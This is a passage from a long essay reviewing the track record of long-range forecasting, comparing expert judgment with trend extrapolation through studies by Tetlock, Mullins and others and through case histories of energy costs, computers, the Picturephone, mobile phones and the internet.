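Muehlhauser ran into this problem repeatedly. For the 2019 review, he also collected old forecasts that he might grade himself and commissioned a new study from researchers who had done similar work. He still could not say how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, and gave seven reasons why.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the internet has been growing since the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in a different decade depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from the same year was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a computer that can beat anyone at chess would qualify.

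Other forecasts are precise but difficult to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million people in the United States would be 14 or older by 2000. The researchers found two sources for the true figure, which differed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or older.

Muehlhauser's third and fourth reasons are that forecasters rarely say in numbers how sure they are and that there is usually no baseline for comparison. These two problems make Kahn and Wiener's list hard to interpret. Muehlhauser is not convinced by attempts to supply a baseline afterwards by working out how random forecasts would have done.

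The remaining reasons concern how organisations run forecasting exercises. Forecasters often have little incentive to be accurate, because nobody plans to check. Muehlhauser found no high-profile long-range study that its own researchers or funders had later graded. Checks do sometimes happen. Rantanen reports that in 1996 Japan's Science and Technology Agency reviewed earlier forecasts and found that 26% of 588 topics from 1970–71 and 21% of 549 from 1976 had been realised. But few exercises compare people or methods on the same questions, and fewer still assign methods at random, so even when accuracy clearly differs, the cause is unclear. Finally, the forecasts may differ in kind from those a modern decision-maker needs.

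Luu's review of futurists suggests that forecasters can go on ignoring their mistakes when nobody insists on a check. The poor predictors in the review never seriously examined their past mistakes, and instead advertised the few predictions that had worked. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could expect to go on living indefinitely. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so the predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15 years. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, whereas Luu counted 7%.

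### Political forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Tetlock's work avoids most of these defects. In the 1980s and 1990s he asked experts for numerical probabilities on political questions with clear answers, intending from the start to score them. Sceptics often cite his early results, which were mostly for forecasts of up to five years. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and, on many topics, simple base rates. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics "ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

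That remark came before the long-range forecasts were due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they said they had worked professionally on the subject.

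They compared the forecasters with two rules. "No change" means saying 0% every time. The base-rate rule means always giving the share of cases in which the event really happened, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is a demanding baseline. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Questions | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
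| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists and non-specialists both beat the two rules, even 25 years ahead. Specialists did much better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference on borders.

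The forecasters were also much better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener. When nuclear specialists put the chance of an event above 50%, it did not happen 23% of the time. On border questions, the figure was about 25% for both specialists and non-specialists. Non-specialists gave more false alarms about nuclear weapons, where 45% of such forecasts failed. People who give numerical probabilities and know they will be scored therefore need not be wildly overconfident, even over long periods.

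How quickly accuracy fell depended on the subject. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues scored how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that would not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast range grew from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

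Sceptics have good answers to these results, several of them from Tetlock and colleagues themselves. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The samples were small, and people spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' success depends heavily on those three countries. Many of the other candidates, such as Sweden and Brazil, were easy to rule out, although Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists kept their lead when only the harder cases were counted. The results show that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always futile, but they do not show how often it works.

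This study has only limited bearing on new technologies. Tetlock and colleagues picked events that happen in 5–25% of cases over 25 years, so the forecasters had a usable base rate, which an unprecedented technology lacks. Nuclear weapons were also not new in 1988. The specialists had to judge which governments would want them, could build them and would withstand foreign pressure, and they had more than 40 years of examples to learn from.

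The difference between the two subjects may be more useful than the overall scores. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps when events have regular causes that specialists can learn but that are not obvious to others. Building a bomb requires a known set of steps, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Among technologies, the steady improvement of computer chips looks like a regularity that specialists can learn, but a discovery that depends on unknown science does not. This distinction would fit the gap between computing and everything else on Kahn and Wiener's list, though nobody has tested it on technology forecasts.

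One of the 1997 questions was more like forecasting an unprecedented technology, because it had no useful base rate. Tetlock and colleagues asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. On average, nuclear specialists said 5% for 10 years and 11% for 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack had taken place by 2022, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had occurred before 2007, and we can't tell from a single outcome which group judged the risk correctly. Both groups gave about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100, so knowing which did better up to 2022 gives no reason to revise the estimate for 2097.

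## The view that extending a trend beats asking people

A third view of the record is that people forecasting new technology would mostly have done better to extend a trend, such as the falling price of solar panels. After grading Kahn and Wiener's list, Albright advised forecasters to look for such trends, especially where falling costs draw in more people who then make further improvements. On nuclear weapons and borders, however, the forecasters in Tetlock and colleagues' 2023 study beat two simple rules, "no change" and the base rate, although the experts in Tetlock's earlier work had struggled to beat base rates on many topics.

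Some researchers have sorted old forecasts by method to test this view. Others have studied energy costs, which people have forecast both by asking specialists and by extending trends.

### Sorting old forecasts by method

In 2011 the US Defense Department had the Tauri Group, an analytics firm, check about 300 old technology forecasts to find out which methods had worked. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Of the nine features they recorded for each forecast, only the method and how far ahead it looked made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made without them, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones.

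Experts did best on one measure, producing the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, even if not near the expected date. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

The firm repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts from numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

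Both studies covered technology only, and many of the forecasts were short. Muehlhauser therefore commissioned a third study from the same firm, by then called Bryce Space and Technology, this time on forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) draws on 16 documents from bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, which published *The Limits to Growth*. The documents covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. The team found 761 forecasts precise enough to grade and established what had happened for 435 of them, usually from at least two sources. A forecast succeeded if it met the 30% rule of Fye and colleagues or, where the forecaster had given a range of dates, if the event fell within that range.

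| Method | Forecasts checked | Hit rate | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 80 | 48% | UN population figures, a NASA study, a UN farming study |
| Qualitative trend | 37 | 41% | One NASA study of space technology |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% | Five studies of the world economy and resources |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | Four documents, over half of the forecasts from one OECD study |
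| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | One RAND study from 1964, plus a single later forecast |

Two other methods had only seven and eight forecasts. Quantitative trends did better than expert opinion by a margin far too large to be chance. They also did significantly better than scenarios, but their lead over models could easily be chance.

### What the hit rates leave out

Mullins reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess, but the table shows that expert opinion did worse. It scored below 21%, the figure Mullins calculated for a guess by assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. In the main analysis expert opinion was not, but that does not show it was better.

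Hit rates barely varied with the length of the forecast. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. But the 30% rule gives long forecasts more room for error, since a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. By Mullins's calculation, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30 years. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, and the longest did only slightly better than it. Muehlhauser does not trust this kind of baseline, and it is crude, but it is enough to show that similar hit rates do not mean similar skill.

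Mullins also found that, for events that happened, long-term forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. After the team removed 12 extreme cases, the date error could not be calculated for 187 of the remaining 423 forecasts (44%) because the event had not occurred. Some of those forecasts were not about timing, but many were too early, and counting them would shift the balance towards forecasts that were too early.

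The experts look pessimistic if we count only the predicted events that happened, which came six years sooner than predicted on average. But only 19 of their 58 predicted events had happened, compared with 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. In this sample, experts were worse at predicting both whether and when events would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues had found.

### One document from 1964

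The poor result for experts rests on 61 forecasts, 60 of which come from one study, in which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND used the Delphi method to question specialists about the next few decades. The predictions of "reliable" weather forecasts, a data store "with wide access" and "high-IQ machines" all come from this study, so unclear wording may explain some of its failures. Another forecast was that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins's researchers pointed out that the bazooka had existed since 1942, and supposed that they had misunderstood the experts.

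Gordon and Helmer's questions were also harder. No one in 1964 could have used a trend line to forecast general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, because there was no data to plot. A trend forecaster would have left that question out, raising the hit rate of trend extrapolation.

Half of the trend forecasts were UN population figures. These succeeded 43% of the time, less often than the other trend forecasts, even though populations change slowly and might seem easier to predict. The trend method leads because of one NASA study of the outlook for space, in which 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) succeeded.

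The nearest thing to a fair comparison is between that study and another from NASA in the same decade, which described trends without fitting numbers to them and succeeded 41% of the time. The study that fitted numbers still did better, but the graders had to use a moderate amount of interpretation on 79% of its forecasts, a larger share than for any other document.

The labels for the methods are also imprecise. Kahn and Wiener's book is classified under scenarios, with 12 successes out of 32, although their list of 100 innovations was as much opinion as anything from RAND.

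Another problem is that Mullins graded every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was fairly good for one made 12 years ahead. Mullins's team marked it wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early. This rule probably hurt the population forecasts, because a small error in the level of a slow-moving quantity becomes a large error in the date. Other grading mistakes favoured the forecasters, as when some predictions that nothing would change received a date error of zero.

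Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 study. That seems right for the ranking of methods. Numerical trends ranked first in all three studies, but the same firm did all three, and none compared two methods on the same questions.

### Energy costs, where both forecast the same thing

Energy researchers have come closer to a direct test. For years they have asked specialists what solar panels, wind turbines and batteries will cost, using expert elicitation, a structured survey in which each person gives a range as well as a best estimate. Many of these technologies have long price records, so researchers can also forecast costs by extending the trend.

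There are two usual ways to extend them. Under Moore's law, as energy researchers use the term, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

Here L is the learning rate, which has been about 28% for batteries. At that rate, a battery pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour today would cost $72 after one doubling, $52 after two and $27 after four. If production grows at a steady rate, the doublings come at regular intervals and the two laws give the same forecast.

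Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies with both expert surveys and cost records, they made model-based forecasts from several past years, using only the data available at the time, and compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

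CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the institute of one of the researchers, reports that the trend models' middle estimates were closer to the true cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. Each method also gave a range that should contain the true cost nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'. The experts showed a milder form of Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence, even though they had been asked to say how unsure they were.

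For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts from both approaches were higher than the actual cost. Verdolini and the other researchers think this probably happened because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once, which neither the experts nor the earlier data had captured. They do not claim that models beat experts in general, because they studied only a few technologies, from related industries, over one period.

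Surveys on wind power show how far expert forecasts can lag behind falling costs. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 wind experts about future costs. The experts' middle estimate was a fall of 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, but costs then dropped much faster. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser et al., 2021) reports the results of a repeat survey in 2020, in which experts expected a further fall of 37–49% by 2050. This was a similar percentage to before, but from a much lower price, so the costs they now expected in 2050 were about half what the first survey had predicted. Offshore wind beat expectations by even more, with costs falling faster than any forecast from 2014, Quartz reported in 2021.

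The errors for batteries were larger. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024, 26 years earlier. The forecasts also disagreed widely with one another, while a learning curve matched the price record almost perfectly. That match is weaker evidence than the 26-year error, because a curve fitted to past prices should match them well.

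Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large computer models behind climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year, which adds up to about 80% over ten years, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate. The projections depended partly on judgment, though they were not judgmental forecasts in the strict sense, because the modelers had to choose how fast solar power could spread and how cheap it could become, and they chose cautiously. Way and colleagues tested their own trend method on past data, then used it to conclude that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting any benefit to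 the climate.

Fear of ridicule may be one reason that people who know a technology well expect it to improve more slowly than it has been improving. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already achieved one. Extending a trend line avoids this pressure. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many published projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

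The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a forecast of "no change" or an extended trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that forecasters underestimated one AI benchmark partly because they did not extend its trend.

### Technologies with no trend to extend

Extending a trend requires past prices, which an unprecedented technology doesn't have, so the method can't be used when people most want a forecast. Solar panels suited Wright's law in 2010 because companies had been selling them for decades, but when Bell Labs showed the first practical silicon cell in 1954, there were no prices to fit a line to.

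An alternative is to ask specialists an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts judge how complex each component is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site, instead of predicting costs. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings, so the reference class depends on a technology's design instead of its name. When its developers tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost range overlapped with what had happened. The test was weak because it covered only three technologies, whose cost histories were already known, but it suggests that rating components is a better use of specialist knowledge than forecasting a price for 2050.

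A forecaster can also look for a related quantity with a longer history, as Albright recommended, but must then judge how that quantity relates to the invention. Someone in 1967 could extend the trend of falling computation costs, but still had to decide what people would do with cheaper computation.

### Choosing the series, the curve and the period

Even with good data, the person extending a trend has to make decisions, and these can matter more than the data. The 2025 paper on batteries, for example, combines a 28% learning rate with production that has been growing by 60% a year, and forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. At 60% a year, production doubles about every 18 months, so it would double 17 or 18 times between 2024 and 2050, and the formula would give a price of about 30 cents. A price of $27 takes only four doublings, so the forecast must assume that growth will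 slow drastically or that something else will stop the price from falling. That assumption is surely sensible, since nobody expects batteries to be nearly free, but it is a judgment about the future, and it changes the answer almost a hundredfold.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds a similar problem with electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. There are several types, and manufacturers in different regions may or may not learn from one another. Even with the same learning rate, cost projections differ materially depending on whether all electrolysers share one learning curve or each type or region has its own. There is no single correct choice.

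A trend forecast also depends on how much of the past it uses. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) fits Wright's law to the cost of launching payloads into space. The fit is close, but a statistical test shows that costs began to fall faster around 2010, so extending the earlier trend would have overestimated later costs. The paper's main forecast, a drop from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, uses the growth in launches since 2010. The paper also tries longer and shorter periods. It is not yet known whether the faster rate will last.

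### When a trend stops

Extending a trend can also overestimate how far costs will fall. Gambhir and colleagues (2021), in a review of how researchers estimate energy costs, warn that material shortages or physical limits on efficiency could prevent costs from falling as they have in the past. Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon had become expensive, a small interruption after years of decline.

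Trend extension does much worse on American energy use. The country consumed about 45 quadrillion British thermal units in 1960 and about 76 quadrillion in 1973, a rise of some 4% a year. The series was long, accurate and very steady. Extending it from 1973 to 2000 at the same rate gives about 220 quadrillion, but actual consumption in 2000 was about 99 quadrillion.

Oil-producing countries cut off supplies in 1973, prices soared, and Americans responded with smaller cars, better insulation and more efficient factories. A 2002 review cited by New Space Economy found that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often failed to allow for such surprises. Energy use had grown steadily, but that growth depended on cheap oil, and the data did not include oil prices. A forecaster who had asked why energy use was growing might have noticed this, and could have given a wider range even without foreseeing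 the embargo.

Forecasting one quantity well is also not enough to predict the others. Renewable energy costs fell faster than experts expected, but Quartz reported that adoption had lagged behind, held up by politics and opposition from established energy companies. A planner in 2010 could have extended the trend in solar panel prices to estimate roughly what panels would cost in 2020, but the trend would have been much less useful for predicting how many countries would be running on solar power.

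## Forecasts of computing and the internet

Old technology forecasts look most accurate in computing and communications, where Albright's judges rated about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts correct. But most of those forecasts were only about whether a device or system would exist. Forecasters did far worse at predicting how many people would buy it or how it would affect society. Several sales forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 or more, some too high and others too low.

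Famous quotations are weak evidence of how well people forecast computing and the internet. People repeat them because they were spectacularly wrong, so they cannot show how often forecasters were wrong, and some are invented. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, which ends with a long list of "clangers", includes a remark that Bill Gates supposedly made in 1981, that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, calls the remark "undoubtedly apocryphal" in *Our Daily Bleg*.

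### How many computers a country would need

Nobody has found a speech or document in which Thomas Watson of IBM predicted a world market for about five computers, a forecast that Kott calls laughable. The earliest printing of the quotation that Shapiro could find was in a 1981 book of misguided predictions, but looser versions are older. A German magazine printed one in 1965. *Annotated Bibliography on Technological Forecasting* (Gray and Nagy, 1974), a guide for planners at the US Social Security Administration, includes a version about the Univac I and a market of six.

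IBM traces the line to its 1953 stockholders' meeting, where Watson's son described a sales trip. The company had shown its plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and received 18. So IBM did underestimate demand, but only for that model on that trip.

Other people did make forecasts like the one attributed to Watson. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that a single machine might well be enough for the whole country. Lord Bowden described a similar forecast in a 1969 lecture, quoted in Landau's *Three digital computers* (2008). Bowden had joined Ferranti, the firm building England's first commercial digital computer, in 1950 and asked the advice of the mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had more experience of calculating machines than anyone else in Britain. Hartree told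 him that the three machines under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Bowden was recalling a conversation from almost 20 years earlier, but he added that Hartree used to tell the story against himself.

The American computer pioneer Howard Aiken has a similar reputation, which he only partly deserves. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken did once say one or two computers would be enough, but he meant for a special kind of use, not for all the country's computing.

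Hartree and Darwin knew as much about computers as anyone alive, and they were right about what the machines could do. They seem to have estimated how many machines scientists would need for the calculations they already wanted. Computers then became cheap enough for payrolls, airline bookings and eventually letters and games, which a count of scientific work in 1950 would have left out.

### What the surveys of the 1960s and 1970s expected

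Kahn and Wiener's 1967 computing forecasts are easier to grade than those in RAND's vaguely worded 1964 Delphi study. Kahn and Wiener expected fax machines, instant electronic banking, pocket pagers and perhaps pocket telephones by 2000. According to Kay's *The future is not what it used to be*, their main error was about size and price. They did not foresee miniaturisation, or that processors would become so cheap that people would own computers instead of using a terminal connected to a giant central one.

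IBM ran a Delphi survey, *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), on how people would use computers in 1985, including from terminals at home. By 1984 about 8% of American households had a computer, but it was usually a stand-alone machine. IBM's staff warned readers not to treat the experts' consensus as "the truth about the future". They also noted that forecasts of welcome developments tend to bring those developments about, and IBM could have had this effect because it made computers.

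Surveys of manufacturing specialists produced more premature forecasts. Baudin (2020) reprints a Delphi forecast with median dates of 1985 for computers to run and optimise complete factories, and 1990 for more than half of all new machine tools to belong to systems under a central computer. Most machine tools sold in 1990 were still stand-alone machines. The 1985 forecast is harder to grade because the specialists said only that such factories would be "a reality", which a single showcase plant might satisfy. Baudin quotes the specialists as a caution to people making similar promises in 2020 under the name "Industry 4.0".

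Forecasts about components did better. Gray and Nagy summarise several by Isaac Auerbach, a computer consultant. In 1970 and 1971 he expected processors to become faster and cheaper, and software to remain troublesome because programmers had no engineering tradition to draw on. He was right about both. He also expected magnetic bubble memory, a new kind of storage, to be available in the second half of the 1970s. Texas Instruments put it on sale in 1977, but disks and memory chips improved so quickly that bubble memory never became more than a niche product.

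Walter Baer of RAND thought in 1977 that any attempt to predict the communications technology of 1990 was "doomed to failure", judging by how much had changed since 1964. Yet his *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s* went on to describe the ways of reaching homes and offices that seemed likely to matter: telephone wires, coaxial television cable, mobile radio and optical fibre. These still carry most of the world's internet traffic to its users.

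A 1971 report by Paul Baran, who helped invent the technique the internet uses to move data, has a better reputation than any of these. Baran and his colleagues at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation he had co-founded, considered what people might do at home if the military's ARPANET network opened to the public, and they included a page of "potential home information services". Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet* presents that page as a tribute after Baran's death in 2011, and Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) calls it "delightfully prophetic". The praise comes from the institute and one of its research directors, who found the page while looking through Baran's papers for something to celebrate. The page shows that a well-placed engineer could imagine the uses of a public network 20 years early, but one page is not enough to judge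 the institute's other forecasts.

### Picture telephones, videotex and mobile phones

In 1970 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million some years later. The 1975 figure is uncertain, since Digital Trends gives it as 50,000 sets in 25 cities. The 1980 figure is better supported, because NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes AT&T's statement that "perhaps one million sets" might make the Picturephone a billion-dollar business by then.

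AT&T's Picturephone service never had more than about 500 subscribers. Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* reports 100 subscribers in 1973, each paying about $169 a month. AT&T spent about $500 million on development and had effectively stopped marketing the service by 1976.

AT&T's Picturephone worked, but it failed commercially. *Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 paper by Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, who blamed the high price, a weak economy and people's unwillingness to get a Picturephone when nobody else had one. It also met no need. People thought a picture would add little to their conversations, and some said they would pay extra not to have the service. AT&T's forecasters could have learned some of this from field tests, but tests could also mislead. A trial in the criminal courts and police of Phoenix, Arizona, went well but did not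 lead to wider use.

Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, reports that trial and explains why such forecasts kept failing. Forecasters usually started from the marketers' idea of what customers would do with a service, so if that idea was wrong, the forecast could be right only by luck. AT&T and others assumed that people in business meetings needed to see one another. Companies had already committed large sums by the time laboratory experiments showed that pictures added much less than expected.

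Standard forecasting methods did not protect against this. One assumed that a new product would spread at the same rate as an earlier successful one. Another estimated how much households would have to spend on such products. Both methods assume success, so they can only give an upper limit on demand. Elton's example is a 1980 forecast of demand for Telidon, a Canadian version of videotex, a service that sent pages of text and graphics to a screen in the home. Elton argues that the forecaster's main task is to estimate the chance of any significant demand. The Delphi method allows for that question, but people who become experts in a new service may have a stake in its rapid growth. Elton thought surveys of potential customers were worthless.

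The planners of Viewtron, a videotex service, made the same mistake about what people want. The newspaper publisher Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched it in 1983 and closed it in March 1986. It required a special terminal and emphasised news from the *Miami Herald*. Its planners had thought of videotex as a way to deliver publishers' material, but, as Elton notes, users turned out to care a great deal about communicating with one another. Videotex did become widely used in France, where the telephone authority gave away terminals for its own service, Minitel, and had millions of them in use by the end of the 1980s.

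In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine because it needed far fewer bits to send the same text. When Elton wrote in 1991, fax had won, apparently because offices found it easier to use, and he presented the experts as having confused technical efficiency with convenience. Electronic mail overtook fax within about ten years, so the experts had picked the eventual winner but expected it to win too soon.

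Forecasters made the opposite mistake about mobile phones. Around 1980, AT&T used a forecast that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. People usually attribute it to the consulting firm McKinsey, but the evidence for McKinsey's role is weaker than the evidence for the number. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says McKinsey gave AT&T the forecast and thought the technology not worth pursuing. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* traces the number to projections that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission, where Craig McCaw, the owner of a small cable television company, found them in 1981. Sisodia, a business professor writing in the 1990s, credits AT&T's own Bell Labs with the forecast. *When Media Are New*, a history by John Carey and the same Martin Elton, calls it McKinsey's "reported" forecast. AT&T may have filed a figure that McKinsey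 had supplied, but these sources don't settle who produced it.

By the end of 2000, the United States had 109 million mobile phone users, about 120 times the forecast of 900,000. RCR Wireless reports that subscribers reached one million less than four years after commercial service began in October 1983, which surprised even the technology's keenest supporters. AT&T withdrew from the business and later paid about $16 billion to re-enter it by buying McCaw's company. McCaw had read the same forecast in 1981 and decided that mobile phones had a better future than cable television.

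A forecast by Motorola, which made mobile phones, suggests that AT&T was not unusual. In 1980 Motorola predicted a total of 207,399 for 2000 in ten large American markets. Time magazine could not tell whether this meant sales or subscribers, and a forecast for ten markets can't be fairly compared with national figures. Even if those markets had only a fifth of the country's users, though, the forecast would have been about 100 times too low.

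Carey and Elton also describe a forecast from the same industry that was too high instead. In 1998 Wall Street analysts agreed that satellite phones would have 30 million subscribers by 2006. The company that had just launched the service went bankrupt the next year, and by 2006 there were about half a million users, many of them emergency workers or people on oil rigs.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Actual | Error |
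|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone subscribers, 1975 | 1970 | 100,000 | At most about 500, at the peak | At least 200 times too high |
| US mobile phone subscribers, 2000 | About 1980 | 900,000 | 109 million | 120 times too low |
| US mobile phone users, 2000 | 1995 | 80 million | 86 million at the start of the year, 109 million at the end | 7–27% too low |
| Satellite phone subscribers, 2006 | 1998 | 30 million | About 500,000 | 60 times too high |

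RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reports the 1995 forecast by consultants at EMCI, and the Clinton White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* gives the figure for the start of 2000. EMCI was forecasting only five years ahead and had more than ten years of sales to study. The error was far smaller once there was a trend to extend, which fits the case for extending trends.

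Price probably explains much of the early error on mobile phones. Motorola's first hand-held model cost almost $4,000 in 1983, and at that price the forecast of 900,000 subscribers might have been too high. Forecasters needed to foresee how far the price would fall, which Hartree had failed to do for computers. Besides falling in price, mobile phones had the advantage that their owners could call any telephone in the country from the first day, whereas a Picturephone could show pictures only to another Picturephone.

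### Predictions about the internet

Elon University, in North Carolina, has the largest organised collection of early predictions about the internet. Its database holds published statements from 1990 to 1995, with their contexts. The collection is better evidence than a list of blunders because it includes ordinary predictions as well as absurd ones. But the quotations are not a sample scored for accuracy, and they lean towards well-known commentators.

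In 1994 Bill Eager, who wrote a book on the "information superhighway", suggested that American revenues from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000. American carriers did not earn that much from data until about 2006. Mobile phone subscriptions, by contrast, grew faster than forecast. There were about 20 million subscribers when Eager was writing, and in 1995 EMCI underestimated how many there would be in 2000.

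One of the best-known pessimistic predictions of 1995 came from Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for tracking down a computer hacker. He wrote in *Newsweek* in February that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change the way government works. He ridiculed the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet, partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money. He was fair about the payment problem as it stood in early 1995, but Amazon started selling books online that July. Stoll had mistaken problems that companies were already working on for permanent limits.

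Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, made a forecast that was easier to check. In December 1995 he predicted in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996 under its own traffic. There were some large failures that year, including one that cut off AOL's customers for 19 hours, but the internet did not collapse. In 1997 Metcalfe acknowledged his error by blending the column with liquid and eating it in front of an audience.

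By the late 1990s most of the errors were overestimates. Nicholas Negroponte, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had correctly predicted that people would buy books online, a forecast Stoll ridiculed. But Caslon Analytics quotes him as saying in 1999 that a billion people would be on the internet by the end of 2000. The actual figure was about 400 million, and it reached a billion in 2005. Telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, encouraged by a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Measurements by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague showed that it was doubling about once a year.

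In 2008 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, predicted that there would be no printed newspapers or magazines within ten years. Stoll had been sure in 1995 that the newspaper was safe. Neither was right. By 2018 American newspapers had lost about half their circulation since 1995, but they still printed millions of copies a day.

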